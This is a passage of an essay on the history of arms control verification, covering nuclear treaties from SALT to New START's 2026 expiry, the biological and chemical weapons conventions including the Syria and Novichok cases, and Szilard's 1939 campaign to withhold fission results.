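The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites rather than inspectors to check compliance with both agreements, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) explains. The treaties called satellites and other intelligence methods "national technical means". Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its own launchers, and a joint commission met to discuss complaints. Relying on satellites spared the Soviet Union from admitting foreigners to its military sites. But satellite images could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone, so a limit on warheads would have been hard to check even if both governments had wanted one.

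Satellites were much better at finding large structures. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a radar deep inland might help guide interceptors. This one was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Siberia. Moscow maintained that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

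The dispute lasted six years. The Soviet government let American congressmen visit the unfinished site in 1987, and in October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty. The Soviet Union then dismantled it. Later Russian accounts suggest that planners chose the site mainly because building in the far north would have cost more. If so, the radar violated the treaty but was not the step towards a national missile defence that some in Washington had feared.

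The ABM Treaty survived this breach. It ended because President George W. Bush wanted to build defences that the treaty prohibited, to protect against missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran. He gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the treaty lapsed in June 2002.

### SALT II

President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna in June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, a ceiling due to fall to 2,250. No more than 1,200 of these could be launchers for missiles with multiple warheads. The treaty also capped the number of warheads on each type of missile.

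A counting rule helped the two sides deal with warheads hidden inside a missile's nose cone. Once a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. Satellites and listening posts could observe the tests, so neither side had to inspect the other's silos. But the rule came late. By 1979 both countries had already deployed hundreds of missiles with multiple warheads, and the treaty ceilings left most of them in place.

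The Senate never ratified SALT II. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote. Both governments said they would respect the treaty's limits anyway. President Reagan ended that policy in 1986, accusing the Soviet Union of violations, and the United States exceeded one of the limits that November by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles.

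### The INF Treaty

SALT did not cover missiles that could reach Western Europe from the Soviet Union but could not reach the United States. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying a mobile missile of this kind, the SS-20, which carried three warheads. NATO responded in 1983 by stationing American missiles in Europe.

Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev settled this contest in December 1987 with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. Both countries could keep similar missiles on ships and aircraft. By June 1991 they had eliminated 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Crews burned, exploded, crushed or launched them while inspectors from the other side watched. The treaty did not require either country to destroy the nuclear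 explosives, which the owner could remove beforehand along with the guidance system.

Inspectors also visited bases at short notice to check the declared numbers. The most intrusive provision let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and gave Soviet inspectors the same right at a former missile-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Votkinsk mattered because it still lawfully assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. The Americans monitored the exits around the clock, measured containers large enough to hold an SS-20 and could X-ray them. They did not need to see the production line, because a completed missile had to leave by the gate. Some writers on AI now take the INF Treaty as a model for monitoring.

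These inspections ended in 2001, after 13 years. The declared missiles had been destroyed a decade earlier, and each side now had only its own intelligence to detect new ones. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. According to American officials, Russia exploited an exception that allowed it to test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. They said Russia used such a launcher to test the 9M729 at ranges over 500 kilometres, then tested it at shorter ranges from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

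Russia at first denied that any such missile existed. It later acknowledged the 9M729 but said its range was only 480 kilometres, and in January 2019 it displayed the missile's container and launcher to foreign officers. American officials did not attend because a static display could not establish the missile's range. Russia also made its own accusations, mainly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. NATO's members supported the American finding, but outsiders could not fully check it because Washington did not publish the intelligence behind it.

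The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. Its stated reason was the 9M729, but President Trump had also complained that China, which never joined, was free to build missiles the treaty denied to the United States. Sixteen days after withdrawing, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of the formerly banned range. Russia has since attacked Ukraine with conventionally armed Oreshnik missiles, whose range the treaty would also have banned.

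Satellites could photograph the radar for years, and its location alone was enough to show a breach. The 9M729's breach depended on its range, which only flight tests could reveal. The political conditions also differed. Shevardnadze admitted the radar breach when Gorbachev wanted better relations and deeper arms cuts, while the dispute over the 9M729 grew worse after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

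### START I and the cuts of the 1990s

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START I, of July 1991 required both sides to reduce their strategic forces rather than just freeze them. Each could keep up to 1,600 missiles and heavy bombers, carrying up to 6,000 "accountable" warheads. To count these, the treaty assigned a standard number of warheads to each type of missile and bomber. A bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many it could hold, so the real arsenals could exceed 6,000. The treaty did not cover short-range weapons or limit the warheads in storage.

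Verification combined the earlier methods. The parties exchanged data on their forces, notified each other when weapons moved, inspected each other's bases and shared the radio signals from missile tests. American inspectors stayed at the Votkinsk gate until 2009. American crews also cut up B-52 bombers in the Arizona desert and left the pieces in the open for Russian satellites to photograph.

The Soviet Union broke up five months after signing the treaty. Russia and the three other former republics that inherited strategic weapons took on the treaty's obligations in 1992, but it did not enter into force until December 1994. It ran for its full 15 years and expired in December 2009.

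Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2026) seems to give START I too much credit in saying that it removed about 80 percent of all the strategic nuclear weapons then in existence. The article says each side had over 10,000 warheads and launchers when negotiations began, and going from 10,000 warheads to 6,000 would be a cut of 40 percent. Much of the remaining reduction came from decisions that went further than START I required.

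Two other agreements had less effect. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. It never entered into force, and Russia abandoned it in June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect. A treaty signed in Moscow in 2002 limited each country to 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads but had no inspections of its own.

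The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, 14 years after SALT I, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), estimates that 12,187 remained in January 2026, a fall of about 83 percent from the peak. Kristensen and colleagues note that most of the decline happened in the 1990s, although officials often attribute it to current or recent agreements. Some of those cuts were made without a treaty. In 1991, President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, with no inspections to confirm the withdrawals.

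Dismantling old warheads has not prevented either country from building better weapons. The treaties mostly let them replace old missiles, submarines and bombers with new ones, and both did. The world total fell by 54 warheads between January 2025 and January 2026. According to the country figures in SIPRI's *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026), the decline was entirely in retired warheads, which fell by 185, while warheads available to the armed forces rose by 131, to 9,745. SIPRI revises its estimates each year, so a small change may partly reflect better information. It still expects the total to start rising, because dismantling is slowing while countries deploy new weapons faster.

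### What New START capped

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. It allowed each side:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed strategic weapons;
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers; and
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers in total, deployed or not.

The limit of 800 was meant to lengthen breakout time. Without it, a country could have kept hundreds of spare launchers and quickly loaded them after leaving the treaty.

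The treaty did not limit warheads in storage or short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States. It again counted each bomber as one warhead. In March 2023 the United States declared 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. Kristensen and colleagues put the deployed American force at 1,670 warheads, partly because they count the weapons stored at bomber bases instead of one per bomber.

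Each country could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the host country had covered to keep their design secret. Satellites had been unable to make this count in 1972. The two sides also exchanged data regularly and had a commission to settle disputes. *Nukes Without Limits* (Dumbacher, 2026) describes how negotiators specified even the inspectors' equipment, including flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape".

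### How New START ended

New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years. In the last months of his first term, Trump sought a shorter extension with new verification measures and a freeze on all warheads, but Russia rejected the proposal. Two weeks after President Joe Biden took office in 2021, he and President Vladimir Putin agreed to extend the treaty for the full five years.

The two governments halted inspections under New START in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States then stopped sending its own. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Putin's conditions for returning were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that future talks involve Britain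 and France.

Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits, and it seems largely to have done so. The State Department judged the suspension a breach but found no large-scale activity above the limits. Its 2024 report added that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of that year. The Federation of American Scientists points out that this finding relied on national technical means, such as satellites, as in the 1970s. Without inspections, the United States could still rule out a large build-up but could not settle a difference of a few warheads.

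In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for one more year, informally and without verification. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea but never replied formally. In early February 2026 negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed a six-month understanding (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). They had not reached one when the treaty expired on 5 February, and Trump called that day for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

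American opponents of continuing New START argued that it covered too little and could not be enforced. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, told a conference in Geneva that the treaty had left the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage" in short-range weapons and had done nothing about China. In 2023, members of the House Armed Services Committee had called the treaty's extension "naive", arguing that limits nobody could enforce did not improve American security. Some experts thought the treaty had already effectively ended because it no longer had inspections.

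Supporters replied that even unverified limits were useful. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, warned the Senate that if the United States ignored Putin's offer and began adding warheads, Russia could outpace it. Her warning is plausible, because both countries keep warheads in reserve and have missiles with room for more. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load its bombers within days or weeks, add about 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months, and add up to 400 to its land-based missiles over a longer period. Russia has similar options, and if both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals might nearly double. The federation thinks this unlikely, since it would be expensive and reduce flexibility.

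### Since February 2026

A few days after New START expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. The United States has made no such promise. Congress had already provided $62 million to reopen the submarine missile tubes that the navy had closed to comply with the treaty. It allowed the work to begin in March 2026.

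Some American analysts want a modest increase in deployed warheads. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told Dumbacher that the United States needs more to cover the growing number of targets in China. Jane Vaynman, an arms control scholar, answered in the same article that Russia and China would probably increase their forces too, leaving the United States with the same problem. Both points are reasonable, but Long's leaves open how many extra targets would justify extra warheads if China keeps building.

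The Trump administration wants China in the next agreement, but China has refused, mainly because its arsenal is much smaller. SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 warheads, against a total of 5,420 for Russia and 5,042 for the United States. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, said in February that Russia and the United States had a "special and primary" responsibility to cut first. SIPRI calculates that even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter of the number in either country's usable stockpile today.

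That disparity makes a three-way limit hard to design. An equal cap of 1,550 deployed warheads would permit a huge Chinese build-up, while separate caps based on present forces would keep China in third place. But China's argument has weakened, because its arsenal is growing faster than anyone else's. China also objects to US arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions, and it suspended nuclear talks with the United States over them in 2024. In May 2026 it joined Russia in condemning Golden Dome, the missile shield that Trump plans to build, as Wang reported in *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability*. The ABM Treaty would have prohibited such a shield.

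American officials have been inconsistent about whether China must take part in arms talks. Trump said in January 2026 that he would make a deal with Russia alone, but after New START expired his officials proposed multilateral talks. By August, Russia was complaining that Washington had declined any dialogue, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no negotiations on limits (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). Their declaration repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The three governments had said the same with Britain and France seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine (The White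 House, *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022)). The day after the summit, the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no basis for expecting negotiations in the near future (RTVE, *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026)).

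## What separates the chemical weapons ban from the biological one?

The strategic arms treaties left both superpowers with thousands of nuclear weapons, but governments banned biological and chemical weapons outright. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a huge scale. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a permanent inspectorate, which has watched members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of weapons. Inspection seems to explain why the chemical ban has worked better, but differences between the two technologies could also account for much of the contrast.

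### Nixon's renunciation of 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, dispose of its stocks and confine its research to defensive work such as vaccines. No treaty required this, and he asked for nothing in return. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

Nixon's advisers had spent about six months reviewing the programme, and many doubted its military value. A biological attack would take days to make anyone ill, its effects would depend on the weather, and the disease might spread to the attacker's own side. The United States could already deter such an attack with nuclear weapons. Advisers also feared that poorer countries would learn from American research how to acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep a biological option,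 but the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, did not. Public opinion mattered too. Many Americans objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and a nerve-gas test in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep in 1968.

In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, published by the US State Department, Nixon kept chemical weapons to deter chemical attacks and to retaliate if deterrence failed. He also ordered officials to stop using the joint term "chemical and biological warfare". The two kinds of weapon were therefore treated separately partly because American officials valued chemical weapons more.

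The United States finished destroying its biological weapons stocks in 1973. Two years later, a Senate committee learned that Central Intelligence Agency staff had defied the order to destroy them by keeping a small quantity of toxin.

### A treaty without inspectors

Britain proposed a separate biological treaty in 1968 but conceded that verification in the usual sense was not possible. The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, then agreed to separate them in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. Nearly 190 states have joined.

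Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also give up the equipment for delivering such agents in war. Because the ban depends on purpose, it covers organisms that nobody has yet discovered or made. But an observer has to judge intentions, since a laboratory might grow the same culture for a vaccine or a weapon.

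A party to the biological weapons ban that suspects another of violating it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Russia made the first formal complaint to the Council in 2022, over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it. The parties also agreed in the 1980s to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and on unusual outbreaks, but many do not send them.

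### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

Soon after signing the convention, the Soviet Union greatly enlarged its biological weapons programme. In 1974 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that worked on weapons under the cover of making medicines and vaccines. Soviet scientists had persuaded the leadership that the new genetics would have military uses, and some officials assumed that the United States had only pretended to give up its own biological weapons. At its peak the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

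In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory there and asked for an explanation in 1980, but the convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. Some American scientists found the Soviet account plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon's government to give up biological weapons.

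Meselson led a team to the city in 1992. The researchers interviewed victims' families and worked out where each victim had been in the days before the outbreak. On 2 April 1979, most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and livestock had died in villages farther along the same line. Tainted meat would not have produced this pattern. Tissue samples that two local pathologists had hidden from the security police also showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

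By then the wider programme had become known. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left convinced they had seen parts of a weapons programme, though their hosts denied it. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and Russia acknowledged that the Soviet programme had continued in breach of the convention. Russia then agreed to mutual visits with the United States and Britain, but the visits stopped within a few years, before any foreigners had entered Russia's main military biological laboratories.

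### The protocol of 2001

The Soviet breach, and the discovery of an Iraqi programme after the Gulf War, persuaded many governments that the convention needed a way to check compliance. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. By 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes and certain other laboratories and plants. A new organisation would have made a limited number of visits to randomly chosen declared sites and investigated suspected breaches.

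In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said that redrafting would not fix it. The George W. Bush administration argued that the proposed site visits would not catch a determined cheat, who could hide weapons work in a legitimate laboratory or leave the site undeclared. It also argued that visitors could learn secrets about American biodefence and steal commercial information from drug companies, and that the protocol might weaken export controls.

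Supporters, including America's European allies, replied that the protocol did not have to catch every violator. Other governments could compare declarations with their own intelligence, and a cheat would have to maintain a cover story under questioning. The host country could also limit what visitors saw. Some critics added that the United States had pushed for weaker visits during the talks before complaining that they were weak.

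The American objections partly conflict, since a visit too superficial to reveal a weapons programme seems unlikely to reveal much else. But a visitor might notice which diseases a country was unprepared for without being able to prove that anyone was making a weapon. The 1991 visits support both sides, because they gave experts strong grounds for suspicion but did not force a confession or close any site.

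In December 2001 the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the treaty's review conference was suspended for a year. The parties did not put verification back on the agenda until 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention, which operates by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that on the first day of the August 2026 session, delegations refused to adopt several paragraphs they had already accepted in informal talks. The United States questioned wording about "legally-binding" verification, and Russia and Iran had objected at recent sessions to the direction of the draft.

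By the end of August the delegations had agreed, formally or informally, to 93.5 percent of the text, but this figure overstates their progress. The chairman had set aside some of the hardest disputes, and no delegation has to honour its agreement on any paragraph if the whole text fails. On verification, the negotiators were mostly discussing what a further working group would talk about, so even complete agreement would not establish inspections. The group's last session was due on 7–11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process "risks imploding" without agreement.

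### How the chemical convention works

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in 1997. It bans the development, production, possession, transfer and use of chemical weapons. It defines a weapon by purpose, as the biological treaty does, so a toxic chemical counts as one unless its owner has it for a permitted use, in a type and amount that suit that use. Unlike the biological treaty, it requires members to declare their weapons and former weapons plants, and to destroy the weapons while inspectors watch. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague.

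Members also declare civilian plants that make or use chemicals of concern. The convention sorts these chemicals into three lists by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them, and applies the strictest rules to those with almost no civilian use. It also covers many ordinary chemical plants that could switch to making weapons. Before the pandemic the OPCW carried out more than 200 industrial inspections a year. Inspectors tour the plant, compare its records with the government's declaration and sometimes take samples. The host may protect trade secrets. Companies accepted this system partly because their trade associations had helped design it and had tested it at working plants.

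The convention covers undeclared sites through challenge inspections, which any member can demand anywhere in another member's territory. The accused government cannot refuse, but it can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over access. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No member has ever requested one. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence, would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, and could expect the accused to demand an inspection in return.

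Destroying the declared stocks took much longer than planned. The original deadline was 2007, with extensions possible until 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, when workers in Kentucky destroyed the last American munition. The total destroyed was 72,304.34 tonnes (OPCW, 2023), more than nine tenths of which had belonged to Russia and the United States. The OPCW had 193 members by then. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed the convention, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

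### Syria

In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in suburbs of Damascus. The United States estimated more than 1,400 deaths. Syria had not yet joined the chemical convention, although the Geneva Protocol had long prohibited it from using chemical weapons. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, and Russia brokered a deal under which President Bashar al-Assad joined the convention and gave up his stockpile. Foreign ships removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals in 2014, and other countries destroyed most of them.

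OPCW experts soon found gaps in Assad's declaration, and by January 2026 they had raised 26 issues and settled only seven (OPCW, 2026). His forces also kept using chemical weapons. OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Latamenah in 2017.

Enforcement was slow. Russia used its veto in 2017 to end a joint UN and OPCW inquiry that was naming the perpetrators, and in 2023 it still maintained that Syria had met its obligations, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, in Briefing, Told ‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist*. The OPCW's members bypassed the veto in 2018 by voting to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and, with Britain and France, in 2018. In April 2021 Syria became the first member to lose its voting rights, which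 the members suspended by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

The full extent of the deception emerged only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. A year later, the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, told members that Assad's government had deliberately left out important parts of its programme (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025)). Assad had declared 26 locations, and inspectors suspected about 100 more. In May 2026 they announced that they had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and in July the Executive Council restored Syria's vote (Associated Press, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026)). In August OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such operation inside Syria since 2014, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

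A budget shortfall now threatens this work. In November 2026 the OPCW lacked a quarter of its $91 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full dues. The new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said she would pause operations in December, possibly including missions to Syria (The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026)).

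### The Novichok poisonings

Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017, and the OPCW certified the result. Less than six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret. The Skripals survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died in July 2018 after her partner found a discarded bottle of the poison. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement.

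More than 20 countries expelled a total of about 150 Russian diplomats, and the United States imposed sanctions. In 2019 the convention's members added Novichok agents to the list of the most tightly controlled chemicals. This closed a gap in declarations and inspections, though the general ban had always covered any poison meant as a weapon.

In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia. German laboratories found a Novichok agent in his samples, and the OPCW confirmed a nerve agent of that type. Western governments put formal questions to Russia under the convention, and the OPCW accused Russia of not answering. Russia's ambassador called the accusations "totally unfounded" (Estado de Minas' *Opaq pede mais transparência a Síria e Rússia* (2021)). The European Union sanctioned several Russian officials, and by 2025 its chemical weapons sanctions,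 including those for other cases, applied to 25 people and six companies, according to Censor.NET's *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*.

Russia has also lost influence in the OPCW. In 2023 it received 65 votes, one short of keeping its Executive Council seat, and it has failed in every election since. In November 2026 it received 46 votes (TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026)). By then the war in Ukraine had added to its isolation. OPCW laboratories had found a riot-control gas, which the convention forbids in warfare, in three sets of samples from the front, but the OPCW's missions did not investigate who had used it. None of these penalties made Russia admit a breach or open a suspected site, and none of its accusers asked for a challenge inspection.

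### Do inspectors explain the difference?

The inspectors' clearest achievement is the verified destruction of declared weapons. Without them, Russia and the United States would each have had to rely on intelligence or the other's word that thousands of tonnes had been destroyed. Even here, inspectors deserve only part of the credit, because Congress had ordered most of the American stockpile destroyed in 1985, eight years before the convention.

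The OPCW has also established facts much faster. It confirmed the poison used in Salisbury within six weeks, whereas outsiders waited 13 years to investigate the deaths in Sverdlovsk. But these cases are hard to compare, because Britain wanted the inspectors and the Soviet Union would probably have obstructed them. Syria is a fairer comparison. Inspectors there could show that the government's declaration was false, but they could not find the missing weapons until the government fell. The truth about Biopreparat also came out mainly through defectors and a change of regime.

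Inspection also didn't stop members of the chemical convention from cheating. Syria deceived the inspectors for 11 years, and Russia deceived them too if Britain is right that it was behind the nerve agent attack in Salisbury.

The technology may explain both why the biological treaty has no inspectors and why the Soviet Union could violate it for so long. Fighting with gas takes tonnes of it, along with factories and depots that inspectors can visit and count. A biological programme can be far smaller and can use the same equipment as a vaccine plant. Its material also multiplies, so a government that destroys its whole stock can grow another from a sample. The kind of accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for plutonium therefore wouldn't work. Britain's doubts about verification in 1968 came from these features, and Biopreparat exploited them.

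Politics also mattered. In 1972 the Soviet Union still refused to let foreign inspectors onto its military sites, but by 1993 American inspectors had spent five years at the Votkinsk missile plant. The chemical industry supported inspections in the 1990s, while American drug companies opposed random visits. If governments had negotiated the biological treaty 20 years later, they might have included at least some checks.

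Iraq offers a rare test of inspectors with strong powers against a biological programme. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors pressed Iraq over purchases of laboratory supplies that far exceeded its hospitals' needs. In July 1995 Iraq admitted to having produced biological agents for an offensive programme, but denied putting them into weapons. It admitted to the weapons in August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Inspectors later demolished the main production plant, which Iraq had presented as an animal-feed factory. Inspections can therefore help expose a biological programme, but Iraq's full admission took four years and a defection, even though the Security Council had imposed the inspectors' powers on a defeated country. The 2001 protocol offered no comparable powers. Visits under it might have made Biopreparat harder to hide, but they probably would not have ended it.

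The Novichok cases suggest that the difference between the two bans depends more on the quantity of a weapon than on whether it is chemical or biological. Inspectors have been effective against chemical weapons that armies store by the tonne, but they face much the same problem with an amount that an assassin can carry in a bottle as they would with a biological laboratory.

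## Did scientists hold back in 1939 and 1975?

Inspectors struggle to find dangerous work in a small laboratory, but the scientists doing it can decide to stop. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, began asking colleagues to keep results on nuclear fission out of the journals. His campaign collapsed within three months, though American journals adopted much of his plan a year later. The molecular biologists who called for a pause in some gene-splicing experiments in July 1974 had more success, and as far as anyone knows every laboratory complied. Szilard had wanted fission research to continue without Germany learning the results, whereas the biologists wanted the experiments themselves to stop until someone had judged the danger.

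### Szilard's campaign

Since 1933 Szilard had been thinking about a chain reaction, in which a neutron would strike one atom and release two more neutrons, which would strike others. He patented the idea and had the British government keep the patent secret. The idea depended on a reaction that nobody had observed, so other physicists had some reason to think him a crank, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explains in Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. In January 1939, Szilard learned that German chemists had split uranium.

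Szilard first approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 percent and called that remote. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it", according to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris. He warned that fission might make bombs possible and said he would cable if American physicists agreed to stop publishing. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how this appeal failed. On 4 February Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his own fission research but not secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases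 neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, wanted to keep it secret, and Fermi reluctantly went along with the majority. They had already sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, so they asked it to delay printing. When the French note appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction could sustain itself. He also thought that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot-Curie would have to stop publishing too, since they could read his results but he could not read theirs.

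At the end of March Szilard and the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal to Paris. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy was possible but drafted instructions for his institute in Copenhagen to wait. A group in Washington that was also studying fission agreed too. The French were now the main group that had not agreed.

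### Why the French published

Joliot-Curie replied around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard answered that this work concerned a harmless side effect and that the group had since promised to cooperate. The French decided to publish anyway.

Weart reconstructed why Joliot-Curie and his colleagues refused the secrecy pact, partly from what they remembered later. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. He and his colleagues expected nuclear power long before any bomb, and they needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for it. They also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, was promoted by two refugees loosely connected to the Columbia group. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. They expected copies of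 the private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union even if everyone cooperated.

In New York, George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, decided to publish. Szilard later learned that a misunderstanding had contributed to the decision. Rabi had discovered that a physicist in Illinois knew about the experiments, and he concluded that the news was spreading. But Szilard had told that physicist himself, under a promise of secrecy.

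On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Germany wrote to two ministries about it, and George Thomson alerted the British government. Weart holds that the paper set off official research in both countries. Governments in 1939 were mostly paying for studies of whether fission had any use, so Grace overstates the paper's effect in saying that it caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Wellerstein attributes the start of the American bomb programme to a British report of 1941.

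### How American journals came to withhold papers

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. When he asked a government committee to organise censorship, an admiral suggested that the scientists do it themselves.

In the spring of 1940, Fermi measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs. The result mattered because a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without capturing many of them, and graphite is a cheap form of carbon. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but this time Pegram sided with Szilard. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium.

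These were individual favours, and they did not cover everyone. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a paper describing the first step towards plutonium. The two Berkeley scientists who wrote it had not seen its connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested.

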